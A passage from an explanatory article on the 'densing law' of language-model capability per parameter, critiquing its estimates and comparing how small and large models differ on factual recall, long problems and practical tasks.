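1. They trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on worked answers to the test questions, with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o.
2. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula without the constant E, loss = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ.
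3. The small models did little better than guessing on the tests themselves, so the researchers used existing open models to find out how scores depend on loss. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this relationship.
4. To find a model's effective size, they ran the calculation backwards, from its score to a loss and from the loss to a number of parameters. They assumed that the reference model had been trained on 1 trillion tokens.

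They applied this method to 29 open models released since 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached by any model up to a given date grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + a constant

Density doubles every ln 2 / 0.007 days, which is 99 days or about 3.3 months. A later version of the study gives about 3.5 months. At either rate, a model from the end of a year would need less than a tenth as many parameters as an equally good one from the start. The fitted line explains about 93 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the highest density.

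For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was released 127 days earlier. By the formula, a model released that much later should need 41 per cent as many parameters to match the older model, and MiniCPM needed about 35 per cent.

### Testing the law

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the tests and reference models they chose. This is a bigger problem than it may seem. If a different reference merely doubled every model's effective size, all densities would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But the effect is different for good and for mediocre models. The corrected Chinchilla formula can illustrate this, although it has different constants and measures loss on ordinary text:

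| Loss of the model being measured | Effective size, reference trained on 1 trillion tokens | Effective size, reference trained on 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 325 billion | 124 billion |
| 1.92 | 5.6 trillion | 0.69 trillion |

Suppose an older model has the first loss and a newer one of the same size has the second. The newer model's density is about 17 times the older one's by one reference and less than 6 times by the other. The results differ because a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can't get below a loss of 1.902 at any size, so a model's effective size rises towards infinity as its loss approaches that limit. A model with a loss below that limit has no effective size. The reference curve also has to be extrapolated a long way. Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters, almost 500 times as many as the largest reference model the researchers trained.

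Another doubt concerns contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. The five tests had been public since at least 2023, and newer models have had more opportunities to learn their answers. Contamination could therefore produce the same rising trend as better training. Even a small model could easily store the answers. The answer to a four-option question contains 2 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, 14,000 answers would fill about 14,000 parameters, plus whatever the model needs to recognise each question. Nobody has measured how much of the densing trend comes from contamination, but testing models on newly written questions would be more convincing than using another set of old ones.

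Extending the trend over several years gives implausible results. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on tests such as MMLU. That tenfold saving over three years corresponds to density doubling about every 11 months. If density had doubled every 3.5 months instead, a model with only 56 million parameters would match the 2023 model. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 14 megabytes of facts, which is very little for an exam covering dozens of subjects. Li's example is rough, and the best small models of 2026 may do better than it suggests, but 7 billion parameters is more than a hundred times 56 million.

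The trend does not hold for rare facts, where Li found no clear improvement in recall at a fixed size. He explains the contrast by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. Better training can shrink the last two groups but not the first. The groups are a way to account for capacity, not separate parts of the network, because the same weights can serve all three purposes. The division explains why density can rise on one test and stay flat on another.

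### What small models still lack

The two models in the first Inkling generation are a good test, since they come from the same developer and appeared two weeks apart. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and Inkling Small has 276 billion. In July 2026 they scored 41 and 40 on the Intelligence Index, but the near tie conceals differences between the tests:

| Test | Inkling Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
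| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89% | 87% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 32% | 30% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 49% | 46% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 31% | 40% |
| τ³-Banking (tasks for a bank's customers) | 15% | 24% |

The smaller model scored slightly higher on all three tests of science and reasoning but answered fewer factual questions correctly on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis calls lower accuracy on that test typical of models with fewer total parameters. When the smaller model didn't answer correctly, it was less likely than the larger one to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer (57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent).

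Factual knowledge also accounts for much of the difference between larger models. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* compares an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. On a version of the factual test that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the DeepSeek model scored 1 and Kimi K3 scored 20. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model uses a computer through typed commands, they scored 14 and 13 per cent respectively.

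Small models also break down sooner as a problem gets longer. Laber and colleagues tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The models had to add lists of up to 500 numbers, check whether brackets were correctly nested, and do two other simple tasks. A program generated the problems at random, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with the length, n, of the problem. Leaving out a small correction for lucky guesses, one can write:

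chance of success ≈ e^(−n/v)

For addition, v was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. This gives:

| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 97% |
| 50 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 76% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% |

The two models would look fairly similar on a test of short sums, but the smaller one would hardly ever succeed on long sums. Across the family, v grew in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power 0.69, so doubling the parameters raised v by about 61 per cent. Size may not be the only cause of this growth, since the largest model began as a Llama model and the other four as Qwen models.

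When these models solved a problem correctly, the length of their answer grew with the length of the problem in much the same way at every model size. A small model therefore uses less compute than a large one on problems it can solve, because it writes about as many tokens and needs less compute for each.

Small models may also have trouble tracking many demands at once. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук*, the developers of Inkling 2 Mini advise against using it for long conversations with many simultaneous instructions, and concede that larger systems beat it at some complex reasoning. In tests of practical work, Inkling Small did worse than the larger Inkling on banking tasks but better on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office assignments, with a rating of 917 against 839. The two models met nearly the same share of the requirements, 20 and 19 per cent, and most of Inkling Small's lead came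 from better presentation.
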